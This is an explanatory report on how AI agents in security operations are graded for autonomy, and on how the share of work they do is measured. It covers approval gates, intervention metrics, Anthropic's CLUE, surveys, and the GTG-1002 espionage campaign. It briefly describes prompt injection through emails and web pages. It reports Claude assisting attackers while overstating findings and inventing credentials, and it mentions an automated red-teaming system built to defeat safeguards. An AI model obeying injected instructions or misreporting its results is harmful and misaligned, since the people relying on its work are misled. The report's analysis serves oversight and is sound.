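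*Autonomous SOC Is a Journey, Not a Destination*, from another security vendor, SentinelOne, ranks the sophistication of the technology, so a simple playbook near the bottom of its scale may have more authority than an AI agent two levels higher. At Level 1, fixed rules can quarantine a computer automatically, while at Level 3, AI can force a user to log in again. Revoking stolen credentials takes a single command, but knowing when to do it is difficult, and the scale includes it only at Level 4, a hypothetical stage that the company says may depend on artificial general intelligence.

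### The first action without approval

On the action matrix, the step from L1 to L2 changes who carries out an action. The step from L2 to L3 changes authority the most, because the agent no longer needs a person's agreement. Up to L2, a wrong verdict on the clerk does no harm unless an analyst accepts it, but at L3 the clerk loses access immediately and stays locked out until somebody notices.

Approval also limits how many mistakes an agent can make. If a manager can approve only 12 requests an hour, a faulty agent can lock out at most 12 people in that hour. Without approval, it could lock out hundreds unless the team sets a cap. A team might let an agent isolate up to five workstations by itself and require approval for any more.

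Attackers can exploit the same change. Agents read emails and web pages in which an attacker may have hidden instructions (prompt injection). An analyst who must approve the resulting action may see that it makes no sense. If the agent needs no approval, the instruction can take effect directly.

The gain in speed also comes at this step. In the earlier example, an agent at L3 could disable the account as soon as it finished investigating, five minutes sooner than if it had to wait for an analyst on shift. Moving from L3 to L4 would save no more time on a routine case, because an agent at L3 already acts without waiting for a person.

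Shuja considers the step from L2 to L3 the largest technical change, because the AI must reason about new situations instead of matching patterns. He puts the main change in trust between L3 and L4, where people stop approving high-impact actions. But low-risk actions already go ahead without approval at L3, so a team removes approval one action at a time. The level of his company's own product, OmniSense, is ambiguous. He describes it as designed toward L3, but whenever its confidence is high, it would carry out high-impact actions without approval and notify people, which is L4 behaviour on his scale.

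Zheng and colleagues also note that once agents act, their failures become unwanted actions instead of bad advice, but their level A3 covers both actions that need approval and reversible actions that do not. Anyone comparing products has to ask each vendor which actions need approval, whichever scale the vendor uses.

### Limits of a single grade

These levels are ordinal at best. They rank arrangements without measuring the distance between them, so a SOC with triage at Level 4 and containment at Level 1 is not at Level 2.5. SAE International forbids fractional levels for cars and does not treat a higher level as better. The formula by Mohsin and colleagues produces decimals, which depend on someone's estimates of complexity, risk and trust despite their apparent precision.

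A single grade also hides differences between tasks. CyberAlly worked at three levels during the port exercises, depending on the task. If an agent closes harmless alerts alone but needs approval for every containment, one grade will misdescribe either its triage or its containment. Grading each task separately avoids this but makes the table longer. Even then, a level shows only what an agent may do, and a percentage is needed to measure how often the agent does it.

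Several scales come from people or companies with their own products to classify. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops an AI security tool called CAI, and CAI is the only example he lists at Level 4. Shuja lists OmniSense at L3, though he says nobody has verified it, and puts SentinelOne's assistant Purple AI at L1. SentinelOne presents Purple AI as an example of Level 2 on its own scale. Shuja says his placements rest on public product descriptions rather than independent tests.

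Zheng and colleagues write from the perspective of a company that deploys agents, and their two scales make vendors' claims about autonomy easier to check. A vendor can demonstrate a product's capabilities, but the customer decides what the product is allowed to do. An autonomy level in a vendor's brochure can therefore describe only the product's capability or its default settings.

### Reasons to stop short of full autonomy

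Shuja's goal is L4. In a shorter account of his framework, he writes that full autonomy may be achievable but "ethically undesirable". Someone has to judge whether a response is proportionate, how it affects privacy and the business, and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable. He values human judgement for this moral reasoning, not for its speed.

Suppose an intruder is using an account that nurses share on a hospital ward. Disabling it would stop the intruder but also keep the nurses from seeing prescriptions. An agent could estimate how likely each harm is, but the hospital still has to decide which one to risk.

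But people could make that decision in advance, because they still set policy at L5. The hospital could forbid any agent to disable ward accounts, for example. Shuja's argument is strongest for situations that people did not foresee when they set the policy. In those situations, keeping people available at L4 helps only if the agent recognises that a case is unusual and passes it on. Shuja lists this ability among the requirements for L4.

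Mayoral-Vilches likewise suspects that full autonomy may remain theoretical, for ethical, legal and strategic reasons. The research firm Gartner went further in December 2024, predicting in a report that there will never be an autonomous SOC. Shuja rejects that prediction, but he counts L4 as a "self-driving" SOC even though people still handle exceptions at that level, so the disagreement is partly about what "autonomous" means.

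## How is the share of work done by AI calculated?

An autonomy level describes what an agent is allowed to do, not how much of the work it does. The agent's share for a given month is the work it did divided by all the work. Alerts, response actions and working hours are all reasonable units to count, but they can give very different shares for the same team.

### One team, four percentages

Suppose a team gets 10,000 alerts a month. Its agent examines 9,900 of them and closes 7,000 with no person looking at them. The team needs 400 containment actions, and the agent takes 40 of these without asking for approval. Since the team deployed the agent, the analysts' work has fallen from 3,000 hours a month to 1,200.

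| Measure | Fraction | This team |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage share | Alerts the agent examines / all alerts | 9,900 / 10,000 = 99% |
| Unattended closure share | Alerts the agent closes with no person looking / all alerts | 7,000 / 10,000 = 70% |
| Unattended action share | Response actions the agent takes without prior approval / all response actions | 40 / 400 = 10% |
| Share of labour hours replaced | (Hours before − hours now) / hours before | (3,000 − 1,200) / 3,000 = 60% |
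| Human interventions per case | Times a person steps in / cases the agent works on | 3,260 / 9,900 = 0.33 |

The team is therefore 99%, 70%, 10% or 60% autonomous, and all four figures are correct.

The coverage share is the easiest to raise, because an alert counts toward it even if an analyst repeats the whole investigation. Brockman writes that AI triages almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before people get involved. This is a coverage share, so it doesn't show how many of those alerts people then examine.

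The unattended closure share depends on whether a later audit counts as a person looking at the alert. If analysts audit 350 of the 7,000 closed alerts a week later, a strict count drops from 70% to 66.5%, and a team seems less autonomous because it checks the agent's work. It is more useful to count only human review that happened before the alert closed and to report audits separately. The denominator also matters, since the agent closed 70% of all alerts but 71% of those it examined.

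The unattended action share comes closest to measuring authority. For this measure, approval means that a person agreed to the particular action. A manager who lets the agent isolate up to five workstations has in a sense approved all five in advance, but such standing permission does not count. If it did, the share would be zero for any agent that kept to its limits.

Shuja's six-level scale bases its targets on an "action rate", which is closer to a closure share despite its name. If this team treated every alert as an incident, its 70% closure share would fall in his L4 range, although people still approve 90% of its containment actions. His rule that the weakest dimension sets the level would probably place the team below L4, but only if someone grades the other dimensions honestly.

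### Counting interventions

The last row of the table assumes that the agent passes 2,900 of its 9,900 cases to an analyst and that each of these counts as one intervention. It also assumes that the other 360 interventions are approvals of containment actions, all in cases that an analyst already had.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, list two other ways to count:

Intervention rate = (1/*N*) Σ *h*ᵢ

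Interventions per step = Σ *H*ᵢ / Σ *T*ᵢ

*N* is the number of tasks. For each task *i*, *h*ᵢ is 1 if a person stepped in and 0 if not, *H*ᵢ is the number of times people stepped in, and *T*ᵢ is the number of steps the agent took. The team's intervention rate is 2,900 / 9,900, or 29%. A CLUE investigation averages 25 tool calls. If the team's agent takes that many steps per case, it takes 247,500 steps in all and people intervene in 1.3% of them, so the team could advertise that almost 99% of its agent's steps need no person.

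An average also doesn't show how unevenly interventions are spread across requests. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) covers requests that an agent system handled on two banking codebases. The mean was 2.9 interventions per request but the median was 2, so some difficult requests took up much more of people's time. People intervened 3 times per request on one codebase and 2.6 times on the other, but requests on the first took fewer rounds of work (6.7 against 9.4), so people intervened about 60% more often per round.

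The calculated share also depends on which kinds of human intervention are counted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Which group appears more hands-on therefore depends on whether approvals or interruptions are counted. A team that removes an approval step should check whether its analysts have started reversing the agent's actions instead.

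### Weighting by severity and reversibility

A plain count treats a mistyped password and an intruder on the payroll server as equal. To correct this, a team can give each alert a weight *w* that reflects its severity:

Weighted closure share = total weight of alerts the agent closes alone / total weight of all alerts

Suppose the 10,000 alerts divide as follows.

| Severity | Alerts | Closed by the agent alone | Share |
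|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 6,800 | 85% |
| Medium | 1,800 | 200 | 11% |
| High | 200 | 0 | 0% |

With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the closure share drops from 70% to 35%. Lassiter and Bent report a set of weights that are closer together, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which other researchers use to grade the harm when an agent breaks a rule. Those weights give a closure share of 58% for these alerts. Neither set is inherently correct, so a team that can choose its weights after seeing the data can pick ones that produce the score it wants.

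Severity labels can also be wrong. If the agent assigns them and mistakes a serious attack for a trivial one, the calculation will give that attack too little weight.

Actions can be weighted by reversibility in the same way. Suppose 300 of the 400 containment actions are easy to undo and 100 are not, and the agent's 40 unattended actions are all easy to undo. If each hard-to-undo action has ten times the weight, the unattended action share falls from 10% to 3%. The weighting matters because irreversible actions are often rare. Anthropic classified nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, mostly outside security, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. At that rate, an agent that had to ask before every irreversible action could still take more than 99% of its actions alone.

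Publishing the separate rows is usually better than combining them. "13% of reversible actions and none of the irreversible ones" is almost as short as "3%", and the reader doesn't have to accept anyone's choice of how to weight the two kinds of action.

### When the mix of alerts changes

The overall closure share is an average of the shares for each alert type, weighted by how common each type is. It can therefore change when the mix of alerts changes, even if nobody has given the agent more authority.

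The share of alerts an agent closes can rise when a team's detection gets worse and fall when it improves. Suppose an agent closes 7,000 of 10,000 alerts, or 70%, including 85% of the low-severity ones. If someone switches on a noisy detection rule that adds 5,000 low-severity alerts, and the agent closes 85% of those too, it closes 11,250 of 15,000 alerts and the share rises to 75%. If the team instead repairs its rules and removes 4,000 needless low-severity alerts, the agent closes 3,600 of 6,000 and the share drops to 60%.

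A team can avoid this by holding the mix of alerts fixed, as statisticians do when they price the same basket of goods every year. The team takes this month's AI share for each type of alert and weights it by that type's proportion of last year's alerts. In both examples this gives 70%, which is right because the agent's permissions and behaviour did not change.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it measured how long Claude Code works without interruption. The typical length of the longest stretches nearly doubled in about three months, to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat from mid-January 2026. The company suspects the fall came partly from growth in its user base, which had doubled by mid-February, and partly from users returning from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work, but it could measure only the net result. It also notes that sampling individual tool calls gives extra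 weight to agents that take many steps, so the resulting figures describe the volume of agent activity better than the number of agents in use.

### Hours that nobody would have worked

The 60% saving in the example comes from timesheets, but it depends on the assumption that the analysts would have kept working 3,000 hours without the agent. If the number of alerts had doubled in the meantime, the agent would have saved more than 60%. If the team had retired its noisiest rules while introducing the agent, only part of the saving would be due to the agent.

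The agent also creates work. If engineers spend 300 hours a month maintaining it and checking its output, people now work 1,500 hours in total and the saving is 50%.

Many published savings figures multiply the agent's output by the time a person would supposedly need, instead of using timesheets. At 75 minutes each, the average in the survey that Expert Insights reported, the agent's 9,900 investigations would count as 12,375 hours a month, about four times as many as the whole team ever worked in a month.

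Anthropic used an estimate of this kind for CLUE, its own agent system. In 30 days CLUE ran about 12,000 queries and 27,000 tool calls, which the company estimates would have taken people 1,870 hours. At 25 tool calls per investigation, that is about 1,080 investigations at 1.7 hours each. The estimate may be fair for an analyst who repeated every step. But Anthropic says that CLUE makes far more queries than an analyst reasonably could by hand, and that it examines weak signals nobody used to have time for. Some of the 1,870 hours are therefore extra work that CLUE made possible. That work may be valuable, but it did not free anyone to do something else.

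The hours AI is said to save can far exceed the hours people would have worked without it. In a customer case study, Anthropic reports that the security company Kai used Claude to remove false positives from 2.5 million findings in software packages, "saving 3 million hours annually". At 2,000 hours per person per year, that is the work of 1,500 full-time employees. Hardly any security team would have hired that many people, and most of the findings would have stayed unread.

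The team can get a better estimate by sending one random sample of alerts to analysts who work without the agent and another to analysts who work with it, then comparing how long each group takes. This takes up some of the hours the agent was supposed to save, which may be why teams seldom do it.

### Splitting and batching

An agent's score also depends on what counts as one item of work. Suppose a routine security scan touches 2,000 computers and sets off an alert on each. The agent recognises the scan and closes all 2,000 alerts on the basis of that one judgement. If each alert counts as an item, the agent has closed 7,000 of 10,000 items that month, or 70%. If the SIEM groups the alerts into a single case, the agent has closed 5,001 of 8,001, or 63%.

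Splitting actions has a larger effect. Before an agent isolates a laptop, it might look up the owner, open a ticket and save a copy of the machine's memory, and afterwards it might notify the help desk. If the team logs all five steps as response actions, its 400 containments become 2,000 actions. People still approve the same 360 containments, but the unattended action share rises from 10% to 82%.

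Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, avoid this by counting only "consequential" actions, meaning those that change something or send data out. They measure the fraction of such actions that an agent can take without approval while it remains protected against hidden instructions in emails and web pages. In practice they use two figures. One is the total number of interventions in tasks that the agent completes. The other is the completion rate with a limited number of interventions, *k*:

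TCR@*k* = tasks completed with at most *k* interventions each / all tasks

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without human help. It is useful alongside the measure of interventions in completed tasks, which can mislead on its own. An agent that fails every task has no interventions in completed tasks, so it gets a perfect score of zero on that measure, but its TCR@0 is also zero, the lowest possible.

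The same work gives an example of batching, in which an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action. Because an outsider could have written the email, the agent would normally have to ask the user ten times. Instead, it can ask once whether the email is trustworthy and then do all ten jobs. In tests on a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, an agent that could plan around the security rules and ask for this kind of endorsement needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than an earlier secure design.

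Reviewing one email instead of approving ten actions saves the user effort, and one careful look may be better than ten hurried clicks. But the user hasn't judged the actions themselves, so if the agent misunderstands the job, the job goes ahead unchecked. In a SOC, an analyst might approve containment actions in batches of ten. The 360 approvals would then become 36, and if the team counted each batch as one attended action, its unattended share would rise from 10% to 91%. The team should count every action in a batch as approved and also publish the average batch size.

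### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known percentage for AI's share of a security operation is for an attack. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic calls it GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) put the AI's share at 80 to 90% of the "tactical work".

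People chose the targets and built the framework that divided each attack into tasks for Claude. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data. It stopped for approval before moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, before using stolen credentials to reach further systems, and before the group decided what data to take. In a shorter web summary, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign.

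#### The basis of the estimate

Anthropic inferred the share from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the group's framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person. Claude also read much more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

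This is good evidence that nobody directed each step, but it doesn't yield a percentage, and Anthropic published neither a numerator nor a denominator. Its report attributes 80 to 90% of tactical work to the AI and 10 to 20% of "total effort" to people. These are shares of different totals, even though the ranges add up to 100%, because total effort also includes choosing targets and building the framework. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude, so any hours the attackers spent checking results or using other tools would be missing.

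The report includes two examples that list what Claude and the human operator each did and for how long. AI's share of the work could be calculated from these in several ways, but Anthropic does not say that it used any of them.

| What is counted | AI's share, finding and exploiting a flaw | AI's share, extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Steps listed | 14 of 16 (88%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Working time | 86–99% | 86–99% |
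| Approvals to go further | 0% | 0% |

The time ranges are wide because Claude's part took one to four hours in the first example and two to six hours in the second, while the operator's took 2 to 20 minutes. Counting requests would put the AI's share above 99%.

#### Objections

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) explains that independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic released no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses or file names, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Without them, outsiders had difficulty confirming the campaign. But the traces would not have confirmed the percentage, because a command in a victim's logs looks much the same whether a person or a model sent it.

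SC Media published two further objections. The first is that only a handful of the 30 targets were compromised, roughly 10 to 17%. This is a reason to doubt the AI's effectiveness, but an agent can do 90% of the work in a campaign that mostly fails. The second objection directly affects the share. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. That human work may not appear in Claude's records, while every pointless step Claude took with a false credential counts as AI work.

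Better records exist for a later case, in which one person used Claude Code and another AI model to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Check Point Research reports that files researchers recovered from the attacker's servers show 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands carried out by the AI, over 34 sessions. If each prompt and each command counts as one step, the AI did 83% of the work. TechRadar, citing the security company Gambit, puts the AI's share at about 75%, but counts only remote commands. The 83% is within Anthropic's range of 80 to 90% for GTG-1002, yet this attacker typed about 32 prompts per session. A share in that range could therefore mean that a person directed the AI closely or that a person only gave a few approvals.

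#### A few decisions against thousands of steps

The share of steps done by AI is a fair guide to how much labour the attackers saved. At six decisions per target, running all 30 attacks to the end would have taken at most 180 decisions. A small group could make that many decisions, but doing the remaining work by hand would have taken a large team.

The share of work done by AI is a poor guide to who controlled the operation. Each approval determined whether hundreds of later steps would happen. In the first worked example, Claude had already found a flaw and written and tested an exploit when it asked for approval. If the operator had refused, the break-in would have stopped there, but Claude would still have done 9 of the 11 steps listed up to that point, or 82%.

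The same is true in defence. If an agent makes 25 tool calls about the payroll clerk's login and an analyst makes one decision, the agent has done 96% of the steps. But the account stays open until the analyst agrees, so a security team that wants to know how fast it can respond has to look at how long the analyst's decision takes.

Anthropic's web summary, published with the full report, dropped the qualification "tactical" and gave the figure as 80 to 90% "of the campaign". A letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) kept both the word "tactical" and the human decision points. But at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, subcommittee chairman Josh Brecheen said the attack showed that complex campaigns could run with "little to no human interaction". Anthropic's summary had also misstated the peak as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic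 corrected a day after publication.

### What to publish with a share

A share is only useful if a reader can recalculate it and compare it with next month's. That requires at least the six items below, which are filled in for the example team's unattended closure share.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Numerator | 7,000 alerts that the agent closed before any person opened them |
| Denominator | All 10,000 alerts that the detection tools raised, with no grouping of related alerts |
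| Period | One calendar month, with any changes to detection rules listed |
| Excluded alerts | None; the 100 alerts that the agent never examined stay in the denominator |
| Who could intervene | No approval before closure; an analyst on shift could reopen any alert at any hour |
| Error rates | Missed attacks found when analysts re-examined a random 350 closures, and how the team chose the sample |

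Exclusions are easy to overlook, so they deserve careful checking. If the team left out the 100 unexamined alerts as "unsupported", its coverage would be 100%, even though those may well be the unusual alerts that most need attention.

The team should take the entry on intervention from its permission settings and approval logs. Anthropic lacked such records for its customers' agents, so it had Claude judge from context whether a person was involved. Claude judged that a person was involved in 73% of tool calls, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there.

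The share should be reported with error rates, because an agent can reach 100% by closing every alert. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) proposes an autonomy score for supply chains based on how often an agent takes the initiative and how often it consults someone, but warns that the score does not measure the quality of decisions. For fixing software flaws, OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* similarly suggests tracking coverage together with the quality of findings, the points where work stalls between people, whether deployed fixes hold, and the human effort and cost.

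## How much detection and response runs without a person today?

No organisation seems to have published a full set of these shares for its own alerts. The evidence comes from two AI companies' accounts of their own security teams, surveys about how much freedom organisations give their AI, and products that contain attacks automatically. At the two companies, AI examines all or nearly all alerts. The surveys suggest that far fewer organisations let AI act on what it finds without approval.

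### CLUE at Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic described CLUE, short for "Claude Looks Up Evidence". The security team used the company's coding agent to write a first version, which was running within a day. CLUE has one part for incoming alerts and another for analysts' questions.

CLUE Triage looks at each alert before an analyst sees it. It gathers background from Slack messages, internal documents, code repositories and data warehouses. It then records a disposition (false positive, true positive, malicious or expected behaviour) and a confidence score, which helps analysts decide where to focus. Given the alert about the payroll clerk's login, it might have found a message from her telling colleagues she was working from abroad that week.

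CLUE Investigate answers questions in ordinary language, such as a request for all failed logins on one system over the past day. A coordinating model assigns the work to several sub-agents, which run database queries in parallel, and then combines their findings into a summary. Bow's team demonstrated it by asking whether three contractors had opened any off-limits documents in the previous two months. Answering this by hand would take at least half a day of searching access logs, comparing permissions and checking how each document was classified. CLUE finished in minutes and listed every query it had run, though a person still asked the question and read the answer.

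Anthropic says CLUE Triage processes every incoming alert, so its coverage share is 100%, which excludes attacks that never set off an alert. The team would like Claude to search continuously for suspicious patterns that no detection rule describes, but for now CLUE responds to alerts.

#### What the 7% measures

Before CLUE Triage, roughly one in three alerts was a false positive. Anthropic says the rate has dropped to 7%, so analysts spend their time on signals that matter. The 7% presumably describes the alerts that still reach analysts, because triage can't change whether a rule was right to raise an alert.

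This rate counts harmless alerts that got past the filter, but not attacks that the filter wrongly removed. Suppose two filters sort 300 alerts, of which 100 are false positives and 200 are real attacks.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives passed to analysts | 15 | 14 |
| Attacks passed to analysts | 200 | 190 |
| False positives among alerts passed | 7% | 7% |
| Attacks missed | 0 | 10 |

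Both filters bring the rate down to 7%, but filter B loses ten attacks. To tell them apart, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the alerts each filter removed.

The labels also affect the rate. CLUE has separate labels for false positives and expected behaviour. A colleague's planned maintenance would probably be labelled expected behaviour, so some of the other 93% may also be harmless. Anthropic does not say whether analysts used the same four labels before CLUE. It also does not say whether the team repaired noisy rules in the meantime, which would have lowered the rate without any AI.

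It is also unclear how many alerts CLUE closes on its own. Filter A removes 85 of the 300 alerts (28%), the fewest any filter could remove to get from one in three to 7%. If CLUE closes the alerts it filters out and nobody looks at them, its unattended closure share is at least 28%. If it only moves them to the bottom of the queue and analysts still open them, the share could be zero.

#### Hours and accuracy

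Anthropic estimated that CLUE's 12,000 queries and 27,000 tool calls in 30 days would have taken 1,870 hours by hand, though people would not have done all of that work themselves.

Anthropic also reports that CLUE makes the work 5 to 10 times faster than manual triage. If that applies to the same 1,870 hours, the work still took 187 to 374 hours, or 10 to 21 minutes for each of about 1,080 investigations. CLUE itself takes only three or four minutes. Analysts may spend the rest of the time reading and checking the results, which would mean that people are still involved in a typical investigation, but Anthropic gives no breakdown.

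Anthropic describes only tool calls that look something up, and mentions no case in which CLUE disabled an account or isolated a computer. In the action matrix, CLUE has wide freedom to read but no published permission to do anything more disruptive, so its unattended action share could well be zero.

The company says accuracy is "harder to quantify than speed". Unlike speed, it can't be measured without knowing the right answer. Analysts review CLUE's dispositions and track disagreements, but the team is still working out how to learn how often Claude catches something an analyst would have missed, and vice versa. Disagreements are an imperfect measure of Claude's errors because the analyst may be the one who is wrong, and because no disagreement is recorded when both call an attack harmless.

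CLUE keeps a transcript of every investigation, so a reviewer can see what evidence it examined and how it reached its verdict. This is very useful when someone already suspects a mistake, but finding unsuspected mistakes among a thousand transcripts a month is much harder. Anthropic is experimenting with running several investigations of the same alert in parallel and comparing the results. If two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, so reviewers can start with those alerts.

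### OpenAI's alerts

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, Brockman said that AI triages almost all of OpenAI's initial alerts. He didn't give a percentage or an error rate, or say how many of these alerts the AI closes.

Brockman added that OpenAI is "increasingly connecting these detections to bounded automated responses", while people keep the highest-impact decisions. The company's planned system for ending tests when nobody answers an alert would be one such response. So OpenAI's software already takes some actions without a person, or soon will, but Brockman doesn't list the actions or their limits. His description would fit software taking most response actions alone, if high-impact decisions are rare, or hardly any, if OpenAI has connected only a few detections so far.

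Brockman is more specific about his personal website. He asked ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI agent, to check the site's security, and it found 13 weaknesses within about 15 minutes. He then asked for repairs, apparently in one general instruction. Over the next hour the agent changed encryption and email settings through his browser, removed an outdated code library and moved the whole site to another hosting company. But a mistake on a simple personal site would have inconvenienced almost nobody, and the agent had no intruder to contain while it worked.

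### Anthropic's goal for automated investigations

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, includes "fully automated attack investigations" by 1 January 2027.

The goal covers customers who misuse Claude to attack others, as GTG-1002 did, but not intruders in Anthropic's own network, which CLUE handles. This misuse can be hard to see in a single conversation because each request may look harmless, so an investigator has to connect patterns across many users and interactions. Anthropic believes it can build a system that does this effectively "with minimal or no human involvement". The first efforts cover possible cyber attacks on some of the company's products.

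People still do part of the work of detection and response. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through both automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team. Without a breakdown between the two, it is hard to say how far the company is from doing this work without people.

The roadmap's description of the goal doesn't define "effective" or "minimal". Another goal on the same roadmap had a clearer test. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has completed or changed, records a promise to build an internal method for getting around Claude's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that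 an automated system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

Anthropic could test the investigations goal in a similar way. It could give the same records to the automated system and to its human investigators, working separately, and compare how many attackers each found and how many innocent customers each flagged. Without such a test, Anthropic could reasonably declare success even if a person read every report before anything happened, because the goal allows "minimal" involvement.

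The investigations goal was still open when Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October 2026. Its wording and deadline were unchanged from the May version, and the list of updates included no progress on it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the roadmap's goals are not binding. Anthropic's record on the other deadlines is mixed. It met the test for the bug bounty goal almost three months early, but postponed part of a project on extreme security measures from May to September.

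Another goal with the same deadline is closer to ordinary SOC work. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both employees and AI models. It calls this "eyes on everything". Meeting either goal would raise the share of activity that AI examines. Anthropic does not say in either description whether AI could then ban a customer or lock out an employee by itself.

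### The 86% in Darktrace's survey

Companies that build AI models are unusual, since they have early access to their own systems and staff who know them well. For other organisations, most of the evidence comes from surveys. The most detailed one on this question is *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) by Darktrace, which sells security software that can isolate and stop attacks.

In an article on the survey results, Darktrace writes that 86% of respondents do not allow AI to take "even small remediation actions without human oversight". Remediation here includes containing an attack. The figure comes from a five-option question about how much autonomy AI has in the respondent's security operations center (SOC). The table gives the results for all respondents and for four groups, including chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives in charge of security.

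| Answer | All | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| AI plays no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

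The 86% is everyone outside the first row, including the few who use no AI for decisions and those who weren't sure. Darktrace's article also replaces "approval" with the broader term "oversight". If an agent isolates a laptop by itself while an analyst watches and can reverse the isolation, there is oversight but no approval. A team that works this way belongs in the first row, so some of the 14% may supervise their AI closely.

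These are percentages of respondents, not of response actions. The example team in the previous section, whose agent takes 40 of 400 containment actions without approval, would give the same answer as a team whose agent takes all 400 that way. If every organisation in the 14% resembled the example team, and all surveyed organisations had the same number of incidents, AI would take 1.4% of all response actions without approval. If the organisations in the 14% let AI take every action without approval, the share would be 14%. That figure is a rough upper limit, and it depends on respondents knowing what their software does.

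There is some reason to doubt that they all do. CISOs were twice as likely as threat analysts to say that AI acts independently, and much less likely to say that it only recommends (5% against 27%). Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how much advanced technology their organisations use, and that the people who work with the tools are more realistic. That is plausible, but the executives and analysts may not have worked for the same organisations, so part of the difference could be real.

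Darktrace surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries with the help of AimPoint Group. Most had leadership roles, and only 8%, or about 123 people, were operators, analysts or incident responders. The 9% of analysts who reported independent action could therefore be as few as 11 people. These group sizes are approximate because the published role shares add up to 112%. All respondents worked for organisations with at least 500 employees, so the survey excludes the small businesses that are least likely to have staff on duty overnight.

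The survey ran online in October and November 2025. Darktrace was still quoting it in August 2026, but the answers predate CLUE's publication, the Hugging Face breach and several generations of AI models. The share of organisations that allow independent action may have risen or fallen considerably since then.

Darktrace also sells automated response, so it has a commercial interest in finding that a large majority still waits for approval. It says in its article that waiting for approval delays the response and recreates the backlog that AI was supposed to clear, and that removing the human can "buy back valuable time". The detailed answers are still useful because anyone can check the headline against them.

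#### Trust and explanations

In the same survey, 74% said they were limiting what AI may do in their SOC until it can explain its decisions better, although 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs. These answers are compatible if respondents want better explanations for actions than for recommendations. An analyst who gets a poorly explained recommendation can check the evidence and decide whether to follow it, but if an AI agent has already disabled an account, the explanation can only help the analyst decide whether to restore it.

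The 89% may also be too high. It is the respondents' own opinion of how well they understand their tools. Darktrace warns that some respondents may have confused different types of AI or believed vendors' exaggerated claims. The warning applies especially to executives and managers, who reported more AI of every type than average.

### Why the surveys seem to conflict

Other surveys suggest that security operations are far more automated. *The Dream Is Real*, a survey of 400 IT and security professionals by the market research firm Omdia, found that 65% of organisations already use agentic AI in security operations. Splunk, which sells a SIEM, distributes the report. The 65% figure is hard at first to reconcile with Darktrace's 86%.

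In Darktrace's survey, 67% of respondents said their security tools used agentic AI, almost the same share as in Omdia's survey. The answer option gave autonomous security operations as an example. Only 14% let AI act independently, so at least 53% had agentic AI in their tools but did not let AI act alone. "Using" an agent can mean anything from a trial on a few old alerts to a system that disables accounts all night.

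One organisation can therefore appear in statistics that seem to contradict each other. The example team would count toward Omdia's 65% because it uses agentic AI, and toward Darktrace's 14% because its agent takes some containment actions alone. It would also fit the 74%, because people approve the other 90% of containment actions and its manager could accurately say that the team limits AI's autonomy until explanations improve.

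The choice of respondents also matters. In a separate survey of 385 professionals in the United States and Canada who evaluate, buy or manage technology for security operations, Omdia called adoption of agentic AI "rampant". People who buy such technology know what the organisation has paid for, but they may not know how often analysts use it. A survey of CISOs in nine countries by Oxford Economics, an economic research firm, found more caution. SecurityBrief UK reports that the CISOs' organisations were moving toward AI but remained wary of letting it make decisions alone. That survey took place in July and August 2025, so timing could also explain some of the difference.

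In that survey, 91% of the CISOs also said privacy concerns made it difficult to share data between departments, 76% mentioned high storage costs and 70% a lack of shared views of the data. These are practical obstacles for a system like CLUE, which depends on access to chat messages, documents and code from across the company. An organisation that can't give an agent this access may buy a similar product and truthfully report that it uses agentic AI, but the agent will have to judge the clerk's login from the login records alone.

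#### Forecasts of a fully autonomous SOC

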